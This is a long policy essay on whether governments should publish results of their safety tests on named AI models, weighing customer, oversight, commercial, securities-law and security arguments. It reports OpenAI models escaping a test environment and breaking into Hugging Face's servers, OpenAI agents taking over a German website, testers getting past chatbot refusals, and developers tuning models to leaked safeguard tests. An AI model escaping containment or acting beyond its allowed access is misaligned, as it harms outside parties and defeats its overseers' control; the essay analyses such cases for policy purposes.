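Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants outside evaluation to be "a second voice" on a developer's safety claims. In his article, republished by Homeland Security Newswire as *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, he adds that if something goes wrong after release, a business that has read a public evaluation is better able to work out whether it set the model up badly or the model had a flaw that nobody could have foreseen.

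This argument depends on publishing results for a named model. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about two months behind American models, while CAISI's put it about eight months behind. If CAISI had published only its criteria, customers would have had no reason to doubt DeepSeek's figure. Nor would a confidential report to Congress have given them one, because legislators could not have shared the correction with the people who had heard the claim.

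A government that only repeated a developer's tests could confirm every figure in the system card and still miss a harm that the developer had no commercial reason to look for. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that evaluation practices suited companies better than regulators or the public. According to Computer Weekly, it said that companies give priority to testing performance and to safety problems that could damage their reputations.

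### Helping customers and operators prepare

Arthur Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, a small company that builds litigation software on other companies' AI models. On 12 June 2026, he was doing development work when he found he could no longer use Anthropic's Fable 5. The Commerce Department had given Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users, and Anthropic had disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. In the *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), a sworn statement supporting Protect Democracy's lawsuit, he said Legion lost access for 18 days, with four of his own large projects unfinished. Changing models partway through a project sets the company back by weeks.

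Rothrock complained that he couldn't read the federal policy, but he took no position on how strict it should be. "A business can plan around rules it can see, however strict they may be," he told the court. He has to decide whether to move some of his few engineers onto back-up systems. His other developers are in Canada, so a new ban on foreign users could shut them out. Publishing the rules would help him with both problems, but publishing a safety score for Fable 5 would not, because he still wouldn't know what score leads the government to act.

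One finding might have helped customers, though. Five Democratic U.S. senators (2026) wrote in August that the government had cited an undisclosed security concern, "later described as a narrow jailbreak finding". If that description is right, a test result set off the ban, although the senators did not say whose test it was. A customer who knew of the finding in June could have asked Anthropic whether it had fixed the flaw. Rothrock added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had the same capability and that the order did not restrict it.

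The senators feared that customers and allies would turn to Chinese models if access to American ones depended on non-public requirements. They noted that a Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the suspension. The rise is some evidence that the suspension helped a competitor, but investors might have reacted the same way to a suspension with published reasons.

Tom Chavez, an investor who founds AI companies, has more use for test results. The *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026) describes his firm's new software, which chooses the best model for each task and so requires knowing how the models perform. The firm can run its own tests on any model that is for sale, so government results would add most for models it can't test, such as unreleased models and versions with their safeguards removed.

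Criminals may use a model against a hospital or water company whether or not it is a customer. The *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), by the editor of Tech Policy Press, quotes an article in which Merve Hickok warned that even many cybersecurity professionals at critical infrastructure companies would not know how models scored under Trump's June order.

Organisations could act on a warning that left out the model's name. If a government announced that a model due within a month could break into a typical company network, a water company could bring forward its security updates. A confidential briefing could give more detail but would reach only the organisations that officials thought to invite. AISI's April report on Mythos Preview was public and came with security advice.

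### Finding errors in the tests

Governments make mistakes too, and Londoño objects that independent scholars cannot check a secret process. They don't know who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions are sound. Jake Taylor, whom Hendrix credits with establishing CAISI, wants the federal government to create public, standardised testing tools. He argues that trusted, independent standards are worth the risk of helping adversaries.

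AISI and CAISI's own publications support the argument for publishing. Readers could spot the conflicting figures for o1 only because the institutes published a long technical report, and they could check CAISI's summary of Kimi K2 Thinking against the scores it published.

Scientists can find mistakes like these without knowing a model's name, but they need the name to repeat a test. They also need to know which safeguards were on, or they may mistake a difference in access for an error. A legislature would be a poor substitute for scientists, since few legislators or their staff could rerun a cyber evaluation.

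Protect Democracy also raises the problem of gaps in testing. In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Independent researchers now designing tests for that kind of failure don't know whether the government's framework already covers it. They may duplicate the government's work or wrongly assume that officials are already testing for a particular behaviour. Publishing a list of the behaviours that officials test for would largely solve this, even without scores.

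### Judging the testing body

Legislators have to decide how much money and power to give a testing body. The American coalition argued that members of Congress need full access to the framework while they work on AI legislation. The Associated Press reported that Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports.

Knowing that CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations on a budget of $10 million a year does little to help Congress judge whether the money is well spent. It would be more useful to know how often CAISI found a serious flaw that the developer had missed, and whether the developer then fixed it. CAISI's private reports on ChatGPT Agent would be strong evidence of its value. Forty tests that confirmed what developers already knew would be much weaker evidence, although independent confirmation has some value.

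Confidential reporting could serve legislative oversight well. The five senators asked for an unclassified reply with a classified annex "if necessary", so they evidently thought they could oversee the policy without making everything public. But this works only if a committee receives the reports, and Byrne's committee had trouble even getting a meeting with AISI. Members who vote to cut a budget because of secret findings also can't explain the vote to their constituents.

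Reports to Congress would not help state legislatures, which are writing their own AI laws. California's legislature was considering SB 813, a bill to designate independent organisations that could verify AI systems against safety standards. Participation would be voluntary for developers. In the *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026), Becker, a state senator who supports the bill, said that no member of the legislature could read the federal framework, so they couldn't decide whether to follow it, add to it or depart from it, and might face claims that federal policy overrode their law. His argument is a reason to publish the federal rules, but not the test results for any model.

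Public reporting could also distort a testing body's work. If its budget depends on what it publishes, it has a reason to favor alarming findings over dull ones and to test the models most likely to produce them.

### Guarding against favouritism

On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, but it did not publish the list. The model remained unavailable to everyone else. Rothrock's company was not included, and he does not know whether any of his competitors were. A few companies also know more than others about the rules. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those given the details. Gold says smaller and open-source developers were generally left out of the talks, and Stan (2026) makes the same point in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

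Chavez argues that this favours established companies even if officials mean no harm, because a start-up has no government-relations department and can't apply for access under criteria it can't see. In a post for Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) is more suspicious of officials' motives. He accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to set companies against one another, and of retaliating against those that restricted how their AI technology could be used.

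None of this proves that officials favoured anyone. Hendrix told the court that journalists had no way to find out whether they had, and that he was not alleging it. Rothrock acknowledged that the records might show that officials applied fair criteria to everyone. In that case, he said, publishing them would do the government little harm.

To expose favouritism, however, officials would have to publish the models' scores as well as the rules. Suppose that officials announce a rule that any model scoring above 60 on a cyber test goes only to trusted partners for its first 30 days. One developer's model scores 70, and officials ask the developer to wait. A rival's model scores 75 and goes on general sale the next day. Someone who knew the rule and how officials had treated each model would see a difference, but might assume that the rival's model had scored 60 or below. The scores would show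 that officials had broken their own rule.

The favouritism argument supports more disclosure than Protect Democracy is asking for. The group has requested the framework's text, the terms of participation, the participants and the criteria for access. Those records could reveal a trusted partner with political connections and no obvious role in security, but they could not reveal whether officials had applied a threshold unevenly, which would require the test scores. A congressional committee could check the scores in private if its majority wanted to investigate the administration, but the companies with the strongest reason to spot unfair treatment would not see them.

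Secret rules may also discourage companies from volunteering their models, because firms that were not briefed on the framework know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Publishing the rules could therefore give the government access to more models, though promising to publish every result could reduce that access. In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

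### Whether the public would see a seal of safety

If a government publishes a good result, people may take it as an official statement that the model is safe. AISI has tried to prevent this from the start. In May 2024 it wrote, "Our work does not provide any assurance that a model is 'safe' or 'unsafe'", as Computer Weekly reported. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised a deeper objection, arguing that safety depends on how and where people use a model, not just on the model itself. A model that passes every laboratory test could still be dangerous in a hospital that relies on it to set drug doses.

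Londoño's version of the first argument runs into this problem because he wants evaluators to tell the public whether a model is safe enough to deploy. A Semafor columnist replied in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that there was little expectation that anyone could truly certify a model as safe. The columnist sees the framework's real use as giving the government a head start on new capabilities, so the secrecy hides less than critics fear. That weakens the argument that publishing builds trust, but not the argument about favouritism, because early access to a powerful model is valuable whether or not anyone has certified it.

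People can overstate a result even when it comes with a disclaimer, as the Commerce Secretary did with CAISI's first DeepSeek report. But silence about results can also mislead people, as Google's reply to its critics about Gemini 2.5 may have done. People who know only that a test took place are probably more likely to assume the model was approved than people who can read a full report. Few readers would have taken AISI's report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as certifying that the model was safe, since AISI described how easily it had got past the model's safeguards.

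The objection is therefore stronger against publishing a pass mark or a one-line summary than against publishing detailed results. It would also change if governments gained the power to approve models, because a published result would then be an official decision to let a product onto the market. People would be right to treat it as one, and the testers would need much stronger evidence than AISI had in 2024. The Ada Lovelace Institute considered testing meaningful only if governments had this legal power, and cited a Politico report that three of the four main developers had failed to give AISI agreed early access. Thierer's objection to licensing suggests that some critics of secrecy would strongly resist such a law.

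### What publication has changed

The best-documented repairs followed private reports. OpenAI fixed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent in one day, before the public knew about them. A developer that expects publicity may work faster, but this case is poor evidence for that, because OpenAI was already offering the product to customers and so had an obvious reason to hurry.

No published government result has clearly delayed a release. Most of the results came out after the models did. Anthropic had decided to withhold Mythos Preview from the public before AISI published anything about it, and the joint report on Kimi K3 came out too close to the model's planned download date for anyone to do much in response.

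Publication has made claims easier to challenge, but there is less evidence that anyone has corrected them. CAISI contradicted DeepSeek's account of V4 Pro, but DeepSeek is not known to have withdrawn it. NIST kept the doubtful figure for o1 when it updated its web summary. After pressure from journalists and parliamentarians, Google belatedly confirmed that AISI had received Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the government had published no result on the model.

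Customers' decisions are the hardest to trace. Rothrock and Chavez described how secrecy affected their businesses, but neither gave an example of choosing or dropping a model because of a government result. Their statements were about the rules, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that such cases are rare. A bank that stopped using a DeepSeek model after reading CAISI's report would also have little reason to announce it.

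Protect Democracy's main example of useful disclosure comes from the private sector. About six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on what had gone wrong, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis. OpenAI also described its planned repairs, including tighter limits on internet access and better monitoring. Publication let other developers check their own systems for the same weakness, though it did not necessarily cause OpenAI's repairs. AISI gave developers a similar opportunity in October by describing how it was changing its security after its own incident with Mythos 5.

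## Commercial reasons for confidentiality

Developers give governments access to their unreleased products and some of their trade secrets. Since Anthropic went public in November 2026, the tests have also produced information that could move its share price, because its main products are the models tested. Developers have fair reasons to want some of this kept private, but no single commercial reason applies to all six items of disclosure, and most of the reasons stop applying on or soon after release day.

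### Unreleased products and launch dates

A rival that learns of a new model early can bring forward its own launch or cut its prices, and customers may put off buying the current model. These risks justify withholding the new model's name, version and dates of access until the developer announces it. The dates are sensitive because a test in March, for example, suggests a launch in April. The same risks can justify hiding the fact that a test took place if everyone would guess whose model it was. A total such as NIST's count of 40 evaluations reveals almost nothing about any one product.

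Anthropic accidentally disclosed details of its next model, Mythos, before announcing it. On 27 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that the company had left the model "sitting on the open internet". The leak consisted of nearly 3,000 unpublished files, according to The News International's *Why federal agencies are secretly testing Anthropic’s new ‘Mythos’ model*. Drafts among them claimed that Mythos scored well above Claude Opus 4.6 in programming and academic reasoning. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 11 days later, and within about another week the press was also reporting that CAISI was testing the model's hacking skills. Anthropic raised a record sum from investors in November, so neither disclosure did any lasting harm that an outsider can see, though a leak about a disappointing model might have done more.

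A launch stops being secret when the developer announces the model, which can be long before the public can use it. A developer may abandon a model without announcing it, so a government would also need a fixed time limit on confidentiality, perhaps six months after the test.

Secrecy can also hurt a good model. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi wrote that Wonder and Argon, two rival models still in their evaluation periods, were "almost certainly no match" for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. His only stated reason was that otherwise "we would hear about it very loudly".

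### Trade secrets and customer lists

The longest-lasting commercial reason for confidentiality is to protect a model's design, its training data and methods, and the workings of its filters, which can stay valuable for years after release. This reason applies to some of the terms of access (such as which internal tools the testers had), parts of the test method, and the details of a repair.

Commercial confidentiality is seldom a reason to withhold a test result. AISI's cyber scores for Mythos Preview do not reveal how Anthropic built the model. However, if testers publish running times and success rates at many levels of spending, a rival may be able to estimate how much computing power the model needs. A list of the exact phrases that trigger a filter also comes close to describing the filter. Testers can leave out those details and still publish the score.

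Theft is a more serious worry. Anthropic warned investors that foreign states, or people hired under false identities, might steal information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Every government that holds a copy of that information is another target. This is a reason for testers to keep few files and delete them promptly, but it has little bearing on whether they publish a score.

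A report on test results can leave out customer lists, which belong to the terms of access. *Claude Project Glasswing* names some of the companies that got early access to Mythos Preview, including Apple, Broadcom and Cisco. For the rest, Anthropic gave only a number, "over 40". *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Some customers like being named. Shares in the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose when Anthropic listed them as partners, according to Kawa's *Anthropic is releasing its new model to select companies*. Others may not want competitors to know what they are using, and a government can reasonably withhold their names until they agree to be named or the relationship becomes public.

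That argument is weaker when officials help to choose the customers. Futurism's *The White House Suddenly Seems Pretty Terrified of Anthropic* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials opposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that a place in the government's trusted-partner programme might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". A customer list that officials helped to choose is partly a record of government decisions, so a developer's wish for privacy shouldn't decide whether the public sees it.

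### Unwelcome comparisons

Developers regularly compare their models with rivals' on tests they have chosen themselves. A government chooses different tests, and a developer's model may score badly for reasons unrelated to the model, such as testing software tuned to a rival's model, as in the joint tests of 2024.

The complaint is fair, but it supports publishing more of the method rather than withholding the result, because readers who know how the testers set up the software can discount the score. A true and properly explained result that reduces a developer's sales is no different from a bad review.

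The developer can reasonably ask for time to check the facts. It might get the draft for five or ten working days, with the right to point out errors and remove genuine secrets. If it disputes the interpretation, the government can print the developer's reply alongside the report. Someone doing this check on the o1 report could have noticed that it gave two different success rates for the same cyber tasks. The government must keep the final decision so that the developer can't use the correction period to block publication.

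### Flaws repaired before launch

A developer may say that a poor result on an early version is out of date once it has fixed the problem. Customers will never use that version, and a headline about it could put them off a sound product.

This justifies delaying publication of the first result until the flaw has been repaired and retested, but not deleting that result. If repaired flaws were never disclosed, a testing body that found and helped to fix 20 serious flaws would have the same public record as one that found none, and customers would not know how much the product's safety depends on a late patch. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described flaws that government testers found and the companies then repaired, so they evidently considered that publicity bearable.

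The wait before disclosure also needs a limit, because a government that waited for every repair to be finished could end up reporting on a model that nobody used any more. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors new models could arrive so quickly that the company might not have time to evaluate and safeguard them.

### Findings that move share prices

Anyone who learns a listed company's test results early may be able to make money from them. CAISI has faced this problem since at least May 2026, when Google DeepMind and Microsoft agreed to supply unreleased models, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, were already listed, but a single model is a small part of either business. Anthropic depends far more on its models. Its shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on 19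 November, valuing the company at over $2 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI was also preparing to list, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

American securities law treats information as "material" if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. For an event that may never happen, the Supreme Court told courts in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) to weigh its probability against its size. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model brings in 40% of that, and that a test result creates a 10% chance of the government suspending the model for 18 days, about as long as Fable 5 was unavailable in June. The expected loss is

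0.10 × 0.40 × (18/92) × $16.96 billion ≈ $133 million,

or 0.8% of the quarter's revenue. If the chance is 70%, the expected loss is about $929 million, or 5.5%, and many investors would want to know. An official who has read the result and knows what the government is planning can tell which figure is closer. Investors can't, and the developer may not be able to either.

In its prospectus, Anthropic treated government action as a business risk, citing the June restrictions and warning that similar ones could do "significant reputational harm" whatever the outcome, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. On the day of the listing, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after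 record IPO*. If he keeps that promise, a bad test result could delay a major product.

According to Axelrod and Engelmyer's *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era*, prosecutors must show that someone traded "on the basis" of material nonpublic information and breached a duty of trust. Some courts require only that the person knew the information when trading, while others require proof that the person used it. Federal employees have such a duty under the STOCK Act of 2012, and a partner company generally takes one on when it agrees to keep a test result confidential, so neither may trade on the result.

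Prosecutors have begun to bring related cases over prediction markets, where people bet on events. Akin Gump's *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes charges against a Google employee and a US soldier, and concludes that misusing corporate or government information may amount to fraud. Fraud law may not cover all government information, however, because a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022) that an agency's confidential plans for a regulation were not "property" under several fraud statutes. A leaked government plan to restrict a model might raise the same problem, while a company's confidential test data would be easier to treat as property.

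Anthropic has taken precautions with its staff. After two early opportunities to sell, most of them must schedule share sales in advance, many at least 60 days ahead, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Those rules don't bind government testers or partner companies. Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all bought shares in a private placement alongside the IPO, and all four or their subsidiaries had been early partners for Mythos Preview. Nothing suggests that any of them traded on a test result, but they had used a powerful model that most other investors could not try.

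Under Regulation FD, a separate American rule, a listed company that gives material information to selected shareholders generally has to make it public, unless they have agreed to keep it confidential. The rule applies to the company, so it doesn't cover a government official who briefs the same shareholders. A company doesn't have to publish every material fact immediately, but it can't mislead investors by disclosing only some of the facts. A company selling shares for the first time has a stricter duty, because its prospectus must not leave out facts if doing so would make it misleading. If OpenAI lists while it knows of a serious unpublished finding, a confidentiality clause will not excuse a misleading prospectus.

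Neither the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) nor CAISI is known to have issued guidance on unpublished test results. Legal commentary has addressed only related issues. Skadden's *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026), which is about the information financial firms feed into AI tools, lists private-company information received under a confidentiality agreement among the harder questions. Two Democratic senators raised a similar fairness problem when they asked the SEC to investigate a plan to sell faster access to President Trump's social media posts. Talking Points Memo's *Senators Urge SEC to Investigate Truth Social Plan to Sell Access* puts the advertised advantage at milliseconds. A trusted partner may get a model weeks before the public, although the purpose is to let it defend its systems.

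Share prices are therefore a reason to control who hears a result and when, but not to keep it secret for long, since a longer delay leaves more time for a leak or an improper trade. A government can keep a list of everyone who knows the result, bar them from trading, and release the confirmed result to the whole market at a preannounced time, as statistical agencies do with employment figures. This process might take days, or a few weeks if the testers need to repeat the test.

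### When developers gain from publication

Companies sometimes support disclosure. In June 2026 OpenAI published a policy blueprint that called for giving CAISI more resources and responsibilities, according to Hindustan Times. In September it asked Congress for mandatory testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting. It also backed SB 813, the Californian bill on independent verification, which the governor had already signed. One of its executives endorsed a plan for compulsory outside safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Common rules would help OpenAI because rivals could no longer save time by skipping tests.

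None of these positions means that a company agrees to the publication of a bad result. The Business Times reported in the same September article that OpenAI officials had known for weeks that the company's agents had taken over a German website, but had kept the incident "under wraps". OpenAI seems more comfortable with outside testing than with making problems public promptly.

Anthropic stood to gain from publicity about Mythos Preview. It published a detailed system card for a model it considered too dangerous to release, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic*. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that people were wondering whether the company was the industry's "boy who cried wolf". AISI's cyber results gave Anthropic independent support, which its own system card could not provide.

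Unlike a finding of weak safeguards, a finding that a model is powerful can work as advertising. If governments published test results only with the developer's consent, the public would probably read much more about what models can do than about how easily people can misuse them.

Developers also have a commercial interest in public rules. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The five senators who wrote to the administration in August feared that American developers were "overcorrecting" for an opaque process. A company could more easily promise customers a reliable service if it could show them the terms of government access.

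### A worked example

Suppose a listed developer plans to launch a model called Heron 4 (all names and figures here are invented). Three weeks before launch, government testers attack its safeguards, and the model answers 80 of 100 harmful requests. The developer repairs a filter one week before launch. The testers repeat the attack and get 5 answers, then try a new variation and get 30.

| Item | Three weeks before launch | At launch | 90 days after launch |
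|---|---|---|---|
| Test took place | Only within a total for all models | Yes | Yes |
| Model and version | No, unless already announced | Heron 4, before and after the repair | Also any later version tested |
| Terms of access | No | Dates, and which safeguards were on | Also any access the developer refused |
| Method | Only the testers' general approach | Type of attack and number of requests | Fuller account, without trade secrets |
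| Results | No | 80, then 5, and 30 for the variation | Also results for the version on sale |
| What followed | No | That the developer repaired a filter | Whether the repair held |

Three weeks before launch, the developer has a good case for silence about Heron 4, because it has not announced the model or had time to fix the fault. The testers immediately tell it everything relevant, and nobody who knows the result may trade the developer's shares. If the developer has already promised investors a launch date, it should be careful about repeating the promise, because the repair might fail.

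After the repair, the developer gets five working days to check a draft of the report. It points out that the testers ran the first test with one filter switched off, and the testers correct the report. The developer also asks them to remove the figure of 80 as unrepresentative. They keep it and print the developer's objection next to it. Publishing only the figure of 5 would make the repair look far better than it was, since the variation still worked 30 times.

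Publishing test results by launch day is difficult, and both joint reports of 2024 came out after launch. A government could publish the main figures at launch and the technical report later, which would still give customers the warning when they need it.

If the repair had failed and the developer had launched anyway, the commercial case for confidentiality would be weaker. Disclosure would embarrass the developer more, but customers would also have a greater need to know, because they would be using a product with a known fault. By the ninetieth day, the developer would still have a commercial claim to secrecy only for the inner workings of the filter, the testers' access to internal tools and the names of unannounced customers.

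## Security reasons for confidentiality

Security reasons for confidentiality can become stronger on release day, because criminals can then use the model that the testers described, whereas most commercial reasons stop applying around that time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that true information causes harm or helps someone to cause it. A government with a test result has to consider how a criminal or a hostile state could use it, and sometimes how the developer could.

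### How a finding could help an attacker

If a government publishes test scores for named AI models, it can save attackers time by showing them which model is best at finding software flaws. This probably matters little for cyber attacks, because attackers can try each model and see whether the attack works. Much of the evidence is also public already. Epoch AI, a research organisation, used public evidence to assess Mythos Preview's cyber abilities. It mentioned the sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's release led to no catastrophe. The lack of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that such models are harmless, since serious break-ins can take months to come to light.

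A ranking could matter more in biology, because people without training can't tell whether a model's answer about a pathogen is right, and checking it would take a laboratory. If a government published which model gives the most accurate answers, they could choose that model without doing the checking themselves.

A finding about a model's safeguards can be more useful to an attacker than a finding about the model's skill. If testers discover that a filter misses harmful requests written in a certain style, anyone who reads about it before the developer repairs the filter can use that style the same day. In the spring of 2026, a New York Times reporter watched AISI's staff get past a chatbot's refusals and obtain instructions for a biological weapon. The newspaper agreed to withhold the chatbot's name for safety reasons, according to the version of the story in The Star.

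Withholding the model's name probably protected less than it seems to, because the same article reported that AISI had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested. An attacker could already assume that the safeguards on any of them would fail with enough effort. The attack method is more useful to an attacker, and AISI withheld it even when it named the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and published how often its attacks worked.

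Test results can also reveal what a government knows. If its published cyber tests cover nine ways into a network and leave out a tenth, a hostile state may conclude that the government has not noticed it. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) criticised the order but accepted that a benchmark could be classified to stop adversaries from working out "which exploits the government can and can't detect". In biology, a test question about one obscure step in a process would confirm that government experts consider the step important.

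Timing matters most when a model finds new flaws in software that people already use. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reported that Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws for roughly 50 partners. Mozilla alone fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser. If a government announced that a model had found hundreds of flaws in one type of hospital software, a month before the supplier could fix them, attackers would know where to look and hospitals could do little. Announcing the flaws on the day the fix was released would give hospitals a reason to install it.

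The software may also belong to the government. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) relayed an Associated Press report that Mythos had identified weaknesses in sensitive US government systems during a testing exercise. It also quoted Senator Mark Warner, who told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, the tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Warner's account is second-hand and goes further than that of the official cited by the Associated Press. Neither man named a system, so a foreign intelligence service could learn that an attack was worth trying but not which systems to target.

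### Leaked test questions

Published test questions may end up in the internet text that developers use to train models, so that later models reproduce the answers from their training data. A developer can also deliberately train a model on questions like the published ones.

Researchers have measured both problems in ordinary benchmarks. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da, Lee and colleagues (2024) wrote new problems to match a popular public set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, although the best models showed little sign of having memorised the public set. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. When they trained a model partly on data from the leaderboard, its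 win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%.

The danger of a leak depends on what the government is testing. If questions about dangerous skills leak, the model's score rises and the government may raise a false alarm. Leaked safeguard tests produce false reassurance, which is worse. Suppose a model complies with 40% of harmful requests. The government publishes its 200 test requests, and the developer trains the model to refuse them. The model now complies with 2% of those requests but 35% of new ones, so a government that reused the old test would wrongly report that the model is safe.

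AISI has given security reasons for secrecy since its early months. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) said that the institute keeps the details of its methodology confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". A private set of questions also lets testers check the public ones for leaks, as AISI did with its cyber problems in May 2024.

Researchers who write biology tests have to worry about both leaks and misuse. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, removed the most sensitive material before publishing 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues (2025) were more cautious with their *Virology Capabilities Test*, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. They published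 scores but did not put the full set of questions on the open internet. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% right, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities.

The virology team therefore named a model, said it had beaten experts and described the test in general terms, but did not release the questions. In the joint reports of 2024, the American institute published its biology results but AISI withheld its own. AISI may be testing more dangerous skills, or models with fewer safeguards, but the independent researchers evidently thought a biology score could be safe to publish.

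### Where each harm begins

Between complete silence and complete publication, a government can choose how much detail to give. The table uses an invented model called Kestrel.

| Level of detail | What the government publishes | Harm that can begin at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | "We tested Kestrel's cyber skills in May." | Usually none |
| Conclusion about a domain | "Kestrel can break into poorly defended company networks." | Attackers learn that the model is useful, and may learn of an unrepaired weakness if the conclusion names a target |
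| Score | "Kestrel completed six of ten simulated attacks, and its nearest rival completed one." | Attackers can rank models, or see whose safeguards fail most often |
| Task description | What the simulated network contains and what the model must do | Developers can tune their models to the test, and hostile states can see what the government tests for |
| Full transcripts | Every prompt, command and answer | Readers can copy a successful attack, and the test questions leak completely |

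The risk increases most when disclosure extends from scores to transcripts, because a transcript of a successful attack is a set of instructions. Even a transcript of a failed attack can help an attacker, since a skilled reader may be able to correct the model's mistakes.

Transcripts of biological tests can stay dangerous for longer than transcripts of cyber tests. Once a supplier has fixed a software flaw and its customers have installed the fix, an old transcript is much less dangerous. Human biology can't be patched in this way, so a correct answer about a pathogen may stay dangerous for decades. A level of detail that would be acceptable in describing a cyber task could be too much for a biological one.

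AISI's post on Mythos Preview gave scores and a general description of the tasks, but no transcripts. It referred readers to a separate paper for more about the simulated company network. The longer description made it easier for developers to tune their models to that test, but a government loses little by describing a test it is about to replace. AISI expected simulations without defenders to stop distinguishing between the best models, and was planning harder ones. By July, two American models were completing the simulated attack more often than not.

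### Two governments and the same kind of model

AISI published its success rates for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Seven weeks later, Trump's order made the benchmark and the threshold for such models classified.

The British government has given its reasons publicly. AISI expected more models with similar abilities and told organisations that "investment now in cyber defence is vital". Two days after its report, two ministers wrote to business leaders. *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026) cited AISI's finding that Mythos was substantially better at cyber offence than any earlier model it had assessed, and its estimate that such capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. The ministers asked companies to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting, meet a basic security standard and sign up for free government warnings. Ofcom, the communications regulator,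 then passed AISI's finding on to operators of essential services.

The ministers' advice would have been the same if Mythos Preview had finished the simulated attack in two of its ten attempts instead of three, so they could have supported the advice with a conclusion and no score. But boards receive many vague warnings about cyber risk, and naming the model and publishing its results probably made this one harder to ignore.

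The American reasons are harder to establish. The White House's order gave no explicit reason for classifying the benchmark. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports amid growing concern about the use of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons. That concern is context rather than an official explanation. The most specific arguments have come from outsiders, including Hickok's point about adversaries. Another, from Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that detailed offensive benchmarks could serve as a "roadmap" for people trying to improve their own attack systems.

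The NSA's role could justify more secrecy than AISI's. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The article also cited a New York Times report that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and to see how well it could find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If the NSA published such results, those governments could fix the weaknesses. AISI used a simulated company network, so publishing its results exposed no real target.

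However, this compares a British research institute with an American spy agency. AISI also shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so Britain may be keeping similar results secret. CAISI is a closer match for AISI, and it published its own cyber scores for Mythos Preview in July, six weeks after the order. Both governments have kept some tests secret and published scores for this model, so they agree more than the order suggests.

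The intended audience also differs. The British letter was for every business in the country, most of which would never be able to try Mythos. The American order relies more on private channels, including a clearinghouse where companies and officials share software flaws and fixes, and early access for trusted partners. These channels can carry details that would be dangerous in public, but they do little for a small manufacturer unaware of the clearinghouse.

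The risks were also somewhat different. Anthropic was not selling Mythos Preview to the public, so a criminal who read AISI's score could not simply buy the model. A model in the American process may go on general sale weeks later. That is a reason to delay a result or leave out detail until the developer has put its safeguards in place, but not to withhold the result permanently, because the developer will probably advertise the model's abilities at launch anyway.

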